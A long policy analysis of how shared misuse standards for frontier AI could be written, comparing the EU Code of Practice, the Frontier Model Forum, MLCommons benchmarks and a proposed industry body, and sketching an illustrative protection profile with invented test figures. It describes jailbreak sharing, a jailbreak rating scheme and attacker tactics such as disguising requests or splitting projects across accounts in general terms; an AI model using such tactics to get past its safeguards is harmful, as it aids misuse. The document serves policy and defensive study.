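A company that hires an outside auditor still has to agree on what the auditor should look for. SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would let private bodies approved by the state verify developers' safety, and developers that passed would gain some protection in lawsuits. Under its 2025 text, a body seeking approval would have had to explain its approach to risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and models acting autonomously. But each body would still have set its own standard for these risks, and developers could have chosen the easiest one, much as makers of card terminals chose their own laboratories.

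The value of an audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 also depends on a separate list of threats, either in the law or in a document it refers to. Without that list, an auditor who checks a developer against its own framework cannot report a missing threat.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are ways to supervise a company, and none specifies a misuse that its models must withstand. The accord is also voluntary, so an auditor appointed under it would presumably start from the company's own list of misuses.

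### The Code beside a collaborative profile

| | Collaborative protection profile | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the pen | Vendors, laboratories, officials and users, by consensus, from requirements that governments wrote | Thirteen independent experts whom the Commission appointed, after consulting companies and others |
| What is mandatory | Every threat and requirement in the profile, with no additions unless it allows them | Four risks and a process for assessing them; developers set the tiers and most of the attackers |
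| How someone tests conformity | A licensed laboratory tests the product against the profile and a national scheme certifies the result | The developer tests its own model, usually alongside outside evaluators it selects, and reports to the AI Office |
| What a refusal costs | Recognition abroad above EAL2, and sales to buyers that insist on the profile | Legal certainty and lighter supervision; the Act still applies |

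The Code handled authorship better than the USB profile did. No vendor could veto a risk, and the resulting list was broader than most companies had chosen for themselves. The USB community narrowed its scope during drafting by adding assumptions, whereas the Code's drafters both narrowed and widened theirs, and partly reversed their retreat on sexual images after the public objected. However, they too made the final decisions in private, and the Code has no equivalent of governments' position statements.

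The profile is much stronger than the Code on testing, because every laboratory works from the same text. Under the Code, an outside evaluator tests a model for a named risk, but the developer's own criteria determine whether the results are acceptable. A developer may also forgo outside evaluators if its model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searches and finds nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is the Code's example of an adequate search.

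The Code does protect evaluators better than the British card industry did. A company normally can't delay publication of evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Torchio and Goodger's main complaint is that the full report on a model need not reach the AI Office until the company releases the model. They want earlier reports and the return of a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. The final text mentions not retaliating against whistleblowers only as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

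A router maker that ignores the network device profile can still sell to anyone who doesn't ask for a certificate, but Meta remains subject to the Act after refusing to sign the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies outside the Code must demonstrate compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The difference could be large, because the Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

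But a company that refuses to sign the Code can also dispute its list of systemic risks. The drafters saw this problem in December 2024, when they noted that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every developer, whether or not it signs, and suggested that the list might belong in the AI Office's guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so Meta could submit an assessment that leaves out manipulation, as its own framework does. The AI Office would then have to use the Act's general definition of systemic risk to show that manipulation belongs in the assessment.

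## Industry bodies: the Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

Under the EU Code, each developer decides which attackers its tests assume and how much help a model can give them before it is too much. Developers could decide these questions together, as the technical communities behind collaborative profiles do. Two industry bodies come close to being such a community. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that six of the largest developers support and run. MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI systems.

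### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a documented record of safety work, and a clear intention to contribute. The first condition keeps out universities, test laboratories and consumer groups. Only the member companies have board seats, one each, and most of the six board members work on policy or public affairs.

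Outsiders have more influence over the tests. The Forum manages a research fund that awarded about $9 million in two rounds, with money from its founding companies and several philanthropies. One recipient, SecureBio, wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use the questions, but each company decides for itself which score is too high.

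The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyberattacks. Its *Publications* list, which runs to 31 July 2026, has no title on manipulation. Five of the Forum's six members have signed the EU Code, which requires them to assess manipulation, so they could discuss it together.

### An agreement to share attacks

In March 2025 the six companies signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities (such as help with chemical weapons). By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which either a researcher or an attacker might ask, but had not yet published it. The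 update gives no figures for how much the companies shared.

The smart card industry's group for sharing attacks also includes test laboratories and government certification bodies, and its scoring rules help determine whether a chip gets a certificate. The Forum's agreement is voluntary, and nothing the Forum has published requires members to test their own models against jailbreaks they learn about.

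Sharing with governments is also voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how a developer may brief an agency, formally or informally, on a new capability or threat. These briefings could give officials early warning, but would include only what the developer chose to share.

### A consensus on amateurs

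*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) is the closest the Frontier Model Forum comes to defining a common threat. Its members' shared threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum bases this consensus on discussions among its member companies and outside biosafety experts, and says the companies' published frameworks typically include slight variations on it. Academics and government officials also took part, but the brief doesn't name them or record any disagreements.

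The companies fully agree only on low-skilled attackers, but they disagree about how to describe them and what to compare the model's help with. The table gives their weapons thresholds as of May 2025 and their cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

| Company | Least skilled attacker, weapons | Help compared with | Attacker named, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anyone who is not an expert | Other public research and tools | Moderately skilled, about undergraduate level |
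| Anthropic | Basic training in science or engineering | Online resources of 2023 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Not specified | None |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other public research and tools | None; the thresholds describe targets and damage |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled, at the highest risk level | Not specified | From low-skilled to expert, depending on the level |
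| OpenAI | Basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | None; the thresholds describe what the model can do |

The labels make the companies look further apart than they are in some places and closer in others. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background, and Microsoft's example of a medium-skilled attacker has a scientific or technical education, so the two may well be describing the same person. Both companies rate helping that person with a known weapon as "high". But only Microsoft has a separate, "critical" level for a model that lets someone with less skill do the same thing.

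A model's measured risk depends on what the developer compares it with. If each new model gives an amateur slightly more help than the tools already on the market, a company that compares it with current tools will see only a small difference each year, although after five years the amateur may be able to do something very dangerous. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, prevents this but becomes less informative as ordinary search engines and textbooks improve. The Frontier Model Forum describes the right baseline as an open question. It also leaves each developer to judge what "significant" help means, but suggests that a common definition would be useful.

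The brief also cautions that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. A shared profile would have to be more definite, since an evaluator needs to know at what point a model fails.

### Which hackers the frameworks leave out

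The Frontier Model Forum found agreement on two thresholds for cyberattacks: a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack without human help. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also explains how to model a threat. A company breaks an attack into steps, finds where attackers usually get stuck, and asks whether the AI model would get them past those points. It should state its assumptions about the attacker's skill, tools and resources, and about which vulnerabilities are in scope, then revise the threat model as it learns how attackers actually use AI.

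These are roughly the contents of the first part of a protection profile, except that each company fills them in alone. The report describes possible safeguards but does not prescribe any combination of them.

It also notes that most members' frameworks have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, although the Forum concedes that these attackers may be able to do the greatest harm. Microsoft's "critical" level is an exception, since it covers a model that enables an expert team to attack hardened targets in new ways.

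Most of the frameworks leave out expert attackers, and the Forum offers two possible reasons for this lack of concern. Experts may get less immediate value from AI tools, and they may pay more attention to international norms. The first reason is plausible, at least for weaker models, because an expert team can already do much of what a model offers. The second is hard to accept because the report's own precedents for a catastrophic attack include NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and that the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military.

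The cyber report also shows how little the Forum's consensus binds its members. It was published on 13 February 2026 and stated that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk. It also listed a cyber threshold for Anthropic, although Anthropic's policy at the time only promised to keep assessing the risk. Eleven days after publication, Anthropic rewrote its framework, and the version it adopted in July has no cyber threshold. The Forum's published membership criteria did not prohibit the change.

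None of these documents commits the six companies to a common list of attackers or exclusions. They are still useful because they put the companies' definitions side by side and in some cases note what is missing. A government group writing essential requirements for AI models could save a good deal of work by starting from them.

### A rating for jailbreaks

The Forum's newest proposal comes nearer to a rule. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, modelled loosely on the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors give each jailbreak four scores from zero to three:

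- **Capability gain:** how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that he could not do with existing tools or models.
- **Capability scope:** whether it works for one narrow task or for unrelated kinds of attack.
- **Ease of deployment:** whether it needs an expert to steer it or a novice can run it.
- **Ease of discovery:** whether finding it takes a large budget or special access, or anyone can look it up.

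The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, but the first score, capability gain, limits the rest. For instance, a jailbreak that gets a model to knock a website offline adds little if criminals already sell that service cheaply, so it would score zero for capability gain, however easy it is to use. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless, and that companies should deal with it through their usual policies.

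The approach makes sense for a security team that has more jailbreaks to fix than it has time for. As a definition of scope, it has the same weakness as the EU Code's exemption for models less capable than a free one, because the baseline moves with the market. If one company releases a poorly protected model that can write a certain kind of malware, jailbreaks that get better-protected models to write it score much lower.

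Anthropic proposed a very similar system in July 2026, though it's unclear whether the company helped write the Forum's draft. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then. Outsiders can at least object to this scoring rule before companies adopt it, which they couldn't do with the companies' own frameworks.

### AILuminate and the attackers it first left out

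MLCommons builds its tests more openly. Its safety working group accepted anyone interested, and its members came from universities and civil society as well as companies. In April 2024 the group published a trial benchmark, version 0.5, and warned that nobody should use it to judge whether a model was safe. The trial covered only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and it simulated typical, malicious, and vulnerable users. The group defined 13 categories of hazard and wrote tests for seven of them.

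Version 1.0, called AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with 12 categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes and sex-related crimes;
- child sexual exploitation;
- indiscriminate weapons, such as chemical or biological ones;
- suicide and self-harm;
- hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property;
- sexual content;
- specialised advice, for example on health or law.

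This is far broader than the Forum's list, and it includes child sexual exploitation, which developers are only asked to consider under the EU Code. It is also shallower, because the test records whether a model gives an unacceptable answer to a request about a weapon, but not whether the answer would bring an amateur closer to building one.

AILuminate has five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", and awards most of them by comparing a model's number of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system, which the evaluators built from openly available models. In a hypothetical case, if the reference system gives 40 bad answers per thousand prompts and a new model gives ten, the new model gets a good grade. Buyers can easily understand this, and the standard can rise as the reference models improve. But a relative grade depends on how good those models are, and beating a weak reference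 system is little evidence of whether ten bad answers in a thousand is acceptable.

The main exclusion was skilled attackers. The malicious user in the trial version asked for harmful things without any technical sophistication, and AILuminate 1.0 also tested models' responses to harmful prompts under normal conditions. Real attackers disguise a request as fiction, encode it, or use a jailbreak posted online. A model could therefore earn a high grade and still fail against an unskilled user who searches for a jailbreak.

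MLCommons later added a separate test for this, a jailbreak benchmark also numbered 0.5, which it describes as a standard way of measuring how well AI systems resist attempts to get past their safeguards. The evaluators apply a range of attack techniques and grade the answers by the same rules as in AILuminate. The result is the "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety performance under normal conditions and under attack. If a model gave acceptable answers to 98% of ordinary harmful prompts but only 75% of disguised ones, the gap would be 23 percentage points.

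Readers need to consider the gap alongside the ordinary grade. A model that answers half of all harmful requests without any jailbreak already has a low grade, so its gap may be small even though it is more dangerous than the model in the example. The gap also depends on which jailbreak techniques the evaluators choose. Developers can train their models to resist those techniques while leaving them vulnerable to newer ones.

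Still, MLCommons revised its scope better than the USB group did. The USB group replaced an open exclusion of one attack with an assumption that owners are careful. MLCommons stated its limits and then built a test for the attackers it had left out. Because that test is separate, older grades keep their meaning, but a buyer who sees a good AILuminate grade advertised has to ask whether anyone also ran the jailbreak test, much as a buyer of a certified firewall has to ask about the firewall module.

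### Measured against the six principles

Under the procedure for collaborative protection profiles, the communities that write the profiles commit to six principles for international standards. The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons have not promised to follow these principles, but the principles are a fair test of whether either body could write a shared misuse scope.

| Principle | Frontier Model Forum | MLCommons |
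|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publishes its papers but keeps shared attacks confidential | Publishes its hazard categories and the limits of its tests |
| Openness | Only large developers can join | Anyone interested could join the safety working group |
| Impartiality and consensus | Six companies hold all the board seats | Mixed membership, including companies whose models it may grade |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Covers the most severe misuse, but members need not act on its papers | Gives buyers a comparable grade, mostly on ordinary requests |
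| Coherence | Sets six frameworks side by side without reconciling them | Uses categories that match neither the Forum's thresholds nor the EU Code's risks |
| Development dimension | All six members are American | Began with tests in English only |

The Forum does worst on openness, though it has a partial excuse. Companies won't describe working jailbreaks in front of outsiders, and a public catalogue of them would help attackers. But the smart card group faces the same problem and still admits laboratories and government certifiers under confidentiality rules. The Forum could do the same without publishing any attacks.

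MLCommons meets more of the principles than the Frontier Model Forum, but it has less influence over the most important decisions. Its tests measure little of the expert help that worries the companies and governments, and no developer has to reach a particular grade before releasing a model.

### The case against company-led standards

By September 2026, three of the Forum's members wanted a stronger body. OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one. The new body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without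 government oversight.

According to 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary safety promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or who could join. Some people in the industry feared that it would become a barrier to entry and that competitors, especially developers of open models, would be shut out of writing the standards. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that such organisations solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution.

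Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson made a similar objection on competition grounds after Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging". His suspicion is reasonable when three companies would write rules that their smaller rivals might have to follow. It applies less to sharing attacks, which the Forum says it already does in compliance with antitrust law. Letting any developer join and publishing the objections would probably ease the concern more than a narrow exemption.

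The Forum has not answered these critics directly, but its director, Chris Meserole, defended its purpose to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. He said he had joined because more powerful models would require trusted channels for the industry to share what it knew about capabilities and risks with the public and policymakers (Meserole, 2026). This is a good reason to have the Forum, but it doesn't explain why companies should write the standards.

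A better reply from the companies behind SAFA is that they asked for government involvement first. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body with US backing. According to the Chinese summary, the White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

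Zuckerberg's position is that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta belongs to the Forum but was not expected to be among the first companies whose models SAFA would assess. It could come under the standards later if its models reached a capability threshold set by SAFA. Governments write the essential requirements for collaborative profiles before vendors have any formal role, whereas three vendors would go first under the White House's instruction.

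## A draft shared misuse profile for frontier AI, and the objections to it

The companies planning SAFA would have to tell its testers which attackers to assume and what a model must withstand. No organisation appears to have published such a specification for frontier AI as a protection profile. Common Criteria experts have begun to write rules for AI, but these mostly concern attacks on AI systems. Researchers have written about misuse but have not turned their work into requirements that a laboratory could test.

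### What already exists

The programme of the 2026 International Common Criteria Conference in Rome (ICCC, 2026) lists several talks on evaluating AI. Only one, by Ilyes Azouani, who directs an AI testing laboratory at the French company CLR Labs, offered a protection profile for AI systems in general. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) describes a modular profile for systems based on machine learning. Laboratories would search for vulnerabilities and try to break in much as they do with other software, concentrating on the AI-specific assets in a draft European standard. A chatbot that hackers cannot tamper with could pass such an evaluation and still explain to any customer how to make a nerve agent.

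One of the international standards bodies' two relevant projects would extend the Common Criteria to AI functions. According to ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, the project will give laboratories guidance on applying the existing assurance requirements to AI, and a new class of functional requirements is also under consideration. Work began on 3 February 2026, according to a page of the same title by DIN, the German standards body.

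The other project, ISO/IEC 25959, adapts attack potential to deep learning. The British Standards Institution's notice of the proposal limits it to image recognition, where an attacker might put a sticker on a stop sign so that a self-driving car reads it as a speed limit. The notice suggests scoring attacks by factors such as computing time and the number of queries to the model. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) reports that eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States are now writing attack scenarios, with particular attention to language models and AI agents. The project's scoring could eventually help rate jailbreaks, where time, skill and number of attempts also matter.

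French evaluators are working on a third approach. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI set up a working group with laboratories in 2025, and ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes methods that are not tied to any particular use.

Seth Nielson of the consultancy Crimson Vista came closer to misuse. Common Criteria tests rely on the same input always producing the same output, which is not true of a language model. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026) presents his two solutions. In the long run, writers of protection profiles could add packages that define guardrails for a model's variable outputs. In the meantime, a vendor could have a product evaluated at EAL2 by treating the language model as an untrusted component and surrounding it with predictable "mediator" programs. The second route is practical, but it excludes the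 model from the security functions that the laboratory examines, so the certificate would depend on the mediators.

Researchers have come closer to setting out what a shared misuse profile would contain. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes techniques that affect a model from techniques that use a model to affect the world. It recommends a common taxonomy of the second kind, which the Frontier Model Forum, developers or MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, could write. The taxonomy would describe what malicious users do, but not which of those actions a model has to withstand.

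*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole class of products. It sets minimum steps that developers may exceed, including identifying foreseeable misuse, such as disinformation and help with weapons. But its "profile" is a set of management practices. Each developer draws up its own list of misuses and sets its own tolerance for risk, so two companies can follow the same steps and end up with different scopes.

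In their student proposal, *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security*, Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies call for one standard across the industry, but to prevent model theft rather than misuse. They cite the payment card industry's standards council as a strong example of companies writing and enforcing their own rules. The British terminals are a reason to be less confident in that approach.

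### A one-page illustration

The profile below is an illustration that no organisation has proposed or endorsed. Its numbers are invented to show how exact a requirement must be before a laboratory can test it.

The **product class** is a general-purpose AI model that a developer offers as a service, together with its safeguards and every tool sold with it, such as web search or the ability to run code.

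**Harms:** deaths or injuries from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; serious damage from cyberattacks on essential services; and large-scale manipulation of the public.

**Attackers:**

- a novice with a general scientific education, an ordinary account, €1,000 and one month, who uses any jailbreak he can find online;
- an expert with €50,000, six months and as many accounts as he can open;
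- an approved customer, who has passed the developer's checks for a version with fewer restrictions, or someone who has taken over that customer's account.

| Threat | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| T.INSTRUCT: a novice gets help with a weapon that he could not have got without AI | The model gives novices no significant help | Two groups of 200 novices attempt a harmless stand-in task, one with the model and one with the internet but no AI. The model fails if its group does better by more than chance would explain |
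| T.BYPASS: an expert finds a jailbreak that works on almost any question, and publishes it | No single method defeats the safeguards on most dangerous questions | Two experts try for 200 hours. The model fails if one method gets useful answers to more than half of a secret set of questions |
| T.SPLIT: an expert spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests and accounts | The developer detects the project and closes the accounts | The laboratory runs 20 such projects for a month each. The developer fails if more than two reach the end |
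| T.ACT: an attacker has the model do the harm itself, for example by breaking into a network | The model refuses, or the developer stops it in time | The laboratory makes 300 attempts on replica systems and simulated audiences, with all tools switched on. One success is a failure |
| T.APPROVED: someone abuses an account with fewer restrictions | The developer checks applicants and notices use outside the approved purpose | The laboratory applies under ten false identities and misuses ten genuine accounts. The developer fails if it approves an application or misses any misuse for a week |

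| Assumption | Who has to make it true |
|---|---|
| A.WEIGHTS: nobody outside the company has a copy of the model's weights | The developer, under a separate security standard |
| A.UNMODIFIED: companies that build on the model do not alter it or switch off its safeguards | Those companies, under their contracts |
| A.MATERIALS: suppliers of dangerous materials check their customers | Suppliers and governments |
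| A.REPORTS: the authorities act on serious cases that the developer reports | Governments |

The draft profile does not cover state intelligence services or the developer's own staff. It also leaves out sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Much weaker models can produce these images, so a wider profile for all image generators should cover them.

**Conformance:** developers may add threats and harder tests, but may not drop a threat or add an assumption.

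The second column of the assumptions table names who is responsible for each assumption, because with the card terminals nobody was responsible for protecting the line between card and terminal. An assumption with no name beside it would be a sign of the same problem. The product class covers every tool sold with the model, so a developer can't submit a version with some of them removed.

The third exclusion is the most open to attack, because the reason for it holds only if somebody writes the wider profile. Until then, the exclusion leaves the harm uncovered, and a campaign group in the drafting community would be right to object.

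### Three developers and eight threats

Critics often expect a shared scope to include only what every company already accepts. That depends on the voting rule and on who votes. Suppose developers A, B and C are considering eight threats (not the five above), and each votes for the threats its own framework covers.

| Threat | A | B | C | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
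| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 8 | No | No | No | 0 |

Company A covers six threats today, and companies B and C cover five each. If the three must agree unanimously, the shared list has two threats. If a majority is enough, the list has seven, so A has to add one threat and B and C two each. No vote among the three adds threat 8, because none of them covers it.

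Outside members can add threat 8, but they must outnumber the developers or persuade some of them to vote for it. If a government expert and a test laboratory join the three developers and both vote for the threat, they lose three to two unless they persuade one developer. Without any developer's vote, it takes four outsiders to outvote the three companies.

The starting list matters as much as the number of votes. If a government puts all eight threats in its essential requirements and the members can remove one only by unanimous agreement, the three developers alone would still remove threat 8, but a single outside member could keep it by refusing to agree. The unanimity rule, which earlier produced a list of two threats, would then produce a list of eight. The governments behind the USB profile also wrote the first document, but they used it to exclude attacks, and the community could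 add assumptions afterwards.

Real companies may not vote this neatly. B might cover threat 3 only because customers expect it, and vote against making that coverage compulsory. Or a large developer might vote to include a threat that is expensive to protect against, and that it already handles, because smaller competitors would struggle to handle it. That would widen the scope for an anticompetitive reason, which is one of the concerns of competition authorities.

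Collaborative profiles rely on consensus, which is closer to unanimity than to a majority vote, so the critics are right about what would most likely happen if developers simply copied the Common Criteria procedure. The EU Code avoided this problem by having independent chairs write the text.

### A minimum, or exact conformance

The illustrative profile sets a minimum, whereas collaborative profiles such as the one for network devices require exact conformance. In the example, three developers and eight threats make 24 combinations, and the companies cover 16 of them today.

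| | Two shared threats (unanimity) | Seven shared threats (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conformance | 6 of 24 certified | 21 of 24 certified |
| Minimum that developers may exceed | Up to 16 of 24 certified | 21 of 24 certified |

Exact conformance and a minimum give the same result when the list is long. When it is short, exact conformance lets A certify its defenses against only two of the six threats it handles. A could keep defending against the other four, but no certificate would show it, and A's managers would eventually ask why they were paying for the work. A minimum lets A certify all six defenses, though it gives A no reason beyond customer demand to keep the extra four.

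Exact conformance lets buyers compare two certificates without reading them closely. If the shared profile were only a minimum, a developer could advertise ten extra threats that it chose because they were easy to defend against. A reasonable compromise is to list the shared and extra threats separately on the certificate and require a laboratory to test both. Because the shared scope might start out short, barring extra threats seems worse than making certificates harder to compare.

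### Users who may be the attackers

Device profiles generally assume that the people who run the device can be trusted. An AI developer can't assume this of its customers, because anyone with an e-mail address may be one and any of them may be the attacker.

Common Criteria can deal with hostile users, as the chip makers' profile does, and the illustrative profile likewise assumes nothing about them.

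A harder problem is that someone planning a poisoning may ask the same question as a toxicology student, whereas no honest cardholder probes a chip with a needle. No safeguard can reliably tell the poisoner from the student by a single question. T.SPLIT and T.APPROVED therefore test whether the developer notices a pattern over weeks. This requires the developer to watch its customers, and some of them will object with good reason.

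If the profile tested only resistance to misuse, a model that refused everything would score well. The laboratory should therefore also ask the model several hundred legitimate questions and publish the share it refuses. The profile probably doesn't need to set a maximum refusal rate, because customers will leave a model that refuses too often.

### A product that can do almost anything

A router has a fairly fixed job, but a general-purpose model may both write poems and control laboratory equipment, and its abilities change with each release. Such models may therefore not form a product class at all.

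The standard allows for differences between products. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) explains that, besides profiles and security targets, writers can use packages, modules, and configurations that combine a base profile with add-ons. A misuse profile could have a base that applies to every model and separate modules for running code, generating video and operating laboratory machines. A firewall vendor can leave out the firewall module. A misuse profile should avoid this by making each module compulsory whenever the developer sells the feature it covers.

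The threats also change less than the product, because they describe what an attacker wants, and a nerve agent is the same thing whichever model helps to make it. It is still unclear how to handle customers who connect a certified model to their own tools. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points to work by its Singaporean counterpart on how evaluators should test AI systems as opposed to models, so officials are still working on the question. Under the illustrative profile, the developer is responsible for what it sells, and a company that adds a dangerous tool would need its own evaluation.

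### What a laboratory can measure

Some of the tests in the illustrative profile are close to the limit of what is feasible, although they look precise. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the model raises the rate only to 15%, the trial needs nearly 700 in each group. A model could therefore pass a trial with 200 people per group and still give a worrying amount of help. The trial must also use a substitute task, because no laboratory can ask volunteers to make anthrax, and people may do better or worse at the real task.

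T.ACT poses a different difficulty, because an attacker can keep trying. If 300 attempts all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. But an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. (Both figures treat attempts as independent, which is generous to the developer, because an attacker learns from failures.) The requirement therefore covers the developer as well as the model, because a low success rate gives little protection unless the developer also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

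Evaluators who search public sources for known weaknesses also have too much to read. According to the British Standards Institution's notice, about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. The editors of ISO/IEC 25959 want scores partly so that laboratories can ignore attacks that need more skill than the evaluation assumes. AISI lists as an open question how to make two evaluations comparable when model settings and scoring rules differ.

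These are good reasons to treat early results with caution, but weaker reasons to wait, because developers already base release decisions on tests with the same faults and choose the pass marks themselves. Under a shared profile the faults would at least be public, and two laboratories could run the same test and see how far their results differ. The first version should probably report results without a pass mark where the science is weakest, which on present evidence is T.INSTRUCT.

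### Giving attackers the list

A public profile shows attackers which threats the defenders have prepared for and, more usefully, which they have not. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, anticipate the complaint that a published threat model is "a roadmap for attackers" but still recommend publishing after redaction and review. Customers can then see whether a product's defences cover the threats they care about, and can take an obvious omission as a sign that the vendor may have invested too little in security. They list projects that have published threat models, including Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, and the exposure notification system that Apple and Google built during the COVID pandemic. It is a position paper and doesn't measure whether publication led to more attacks.

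Their examples also come from ordinary software, where the vendor can usually fix a published weakness. An AI developer may not know how to fix a jailbreak without making the model worse for everyone. The best answer is to publish the threats, attackers, assumptions and exclusions but restrict access to the attack methods, as the smart card industry does with its attack catalogue. Ee and colleagues urge whoever keeps a database of malicious techniques to consider limiting public access.

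The illustrative profile separates public from restricted material in roughly the right place. A criminal could think of "An expert spreads a project over many accounts" without reading it there, and the secret questions would stay secret. But publishing that a developer may miss misuse for almost a week before failing would help anyone who needs only three days, so that number belongs in the restricted part.

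### Competition law

Competition authorities have reason to take an interest when competitors meet to decide what their products must do. The American debate in late 2026 was mostly about the idea of an agreement among developers to slow down. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a lawsuit over alleged coordination of that kind. A shared list of threats carries much less legal risk, but some of the same law applies.

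Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes where competition law probably limits cooperation between AI companies. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing technical information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures and defensive measures, was unlikely to raise competition concerns. Sharing jailbreaks and incident reports is similar. Discussions of release dates, training budgets, deployment conditions and technical standards are more likely to raise concerns, because they affect what companies sell and when.

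On this view, the two parts of a misuse profile carry different risks. Agreeing that novices may seek help with weapons is close to sharing threat information. Agreeing on the tests a model must pass before release sets a technical standard, which could keep a small company out of the market if each evaluation needs 400 volunteers and a month of surveillance. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies already fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

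The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a panel of competition experts on coordinated slowdowns. Most rejected an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought that a standard-setting organisation could address safety within existing law, while another recalled that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third cited the Supreme Court's decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. If that case applies, developers can't justify a restraint on competition merely by showing that it makes the public safer.

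The legal routes that remain are usable but not completely reliable:

- Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. It reopened this service in July 2026, then withdrew a letter from 1987 a month later, as Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, point out.
- Existing statutes that shelter joint research give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, which considers agreements to slow down.
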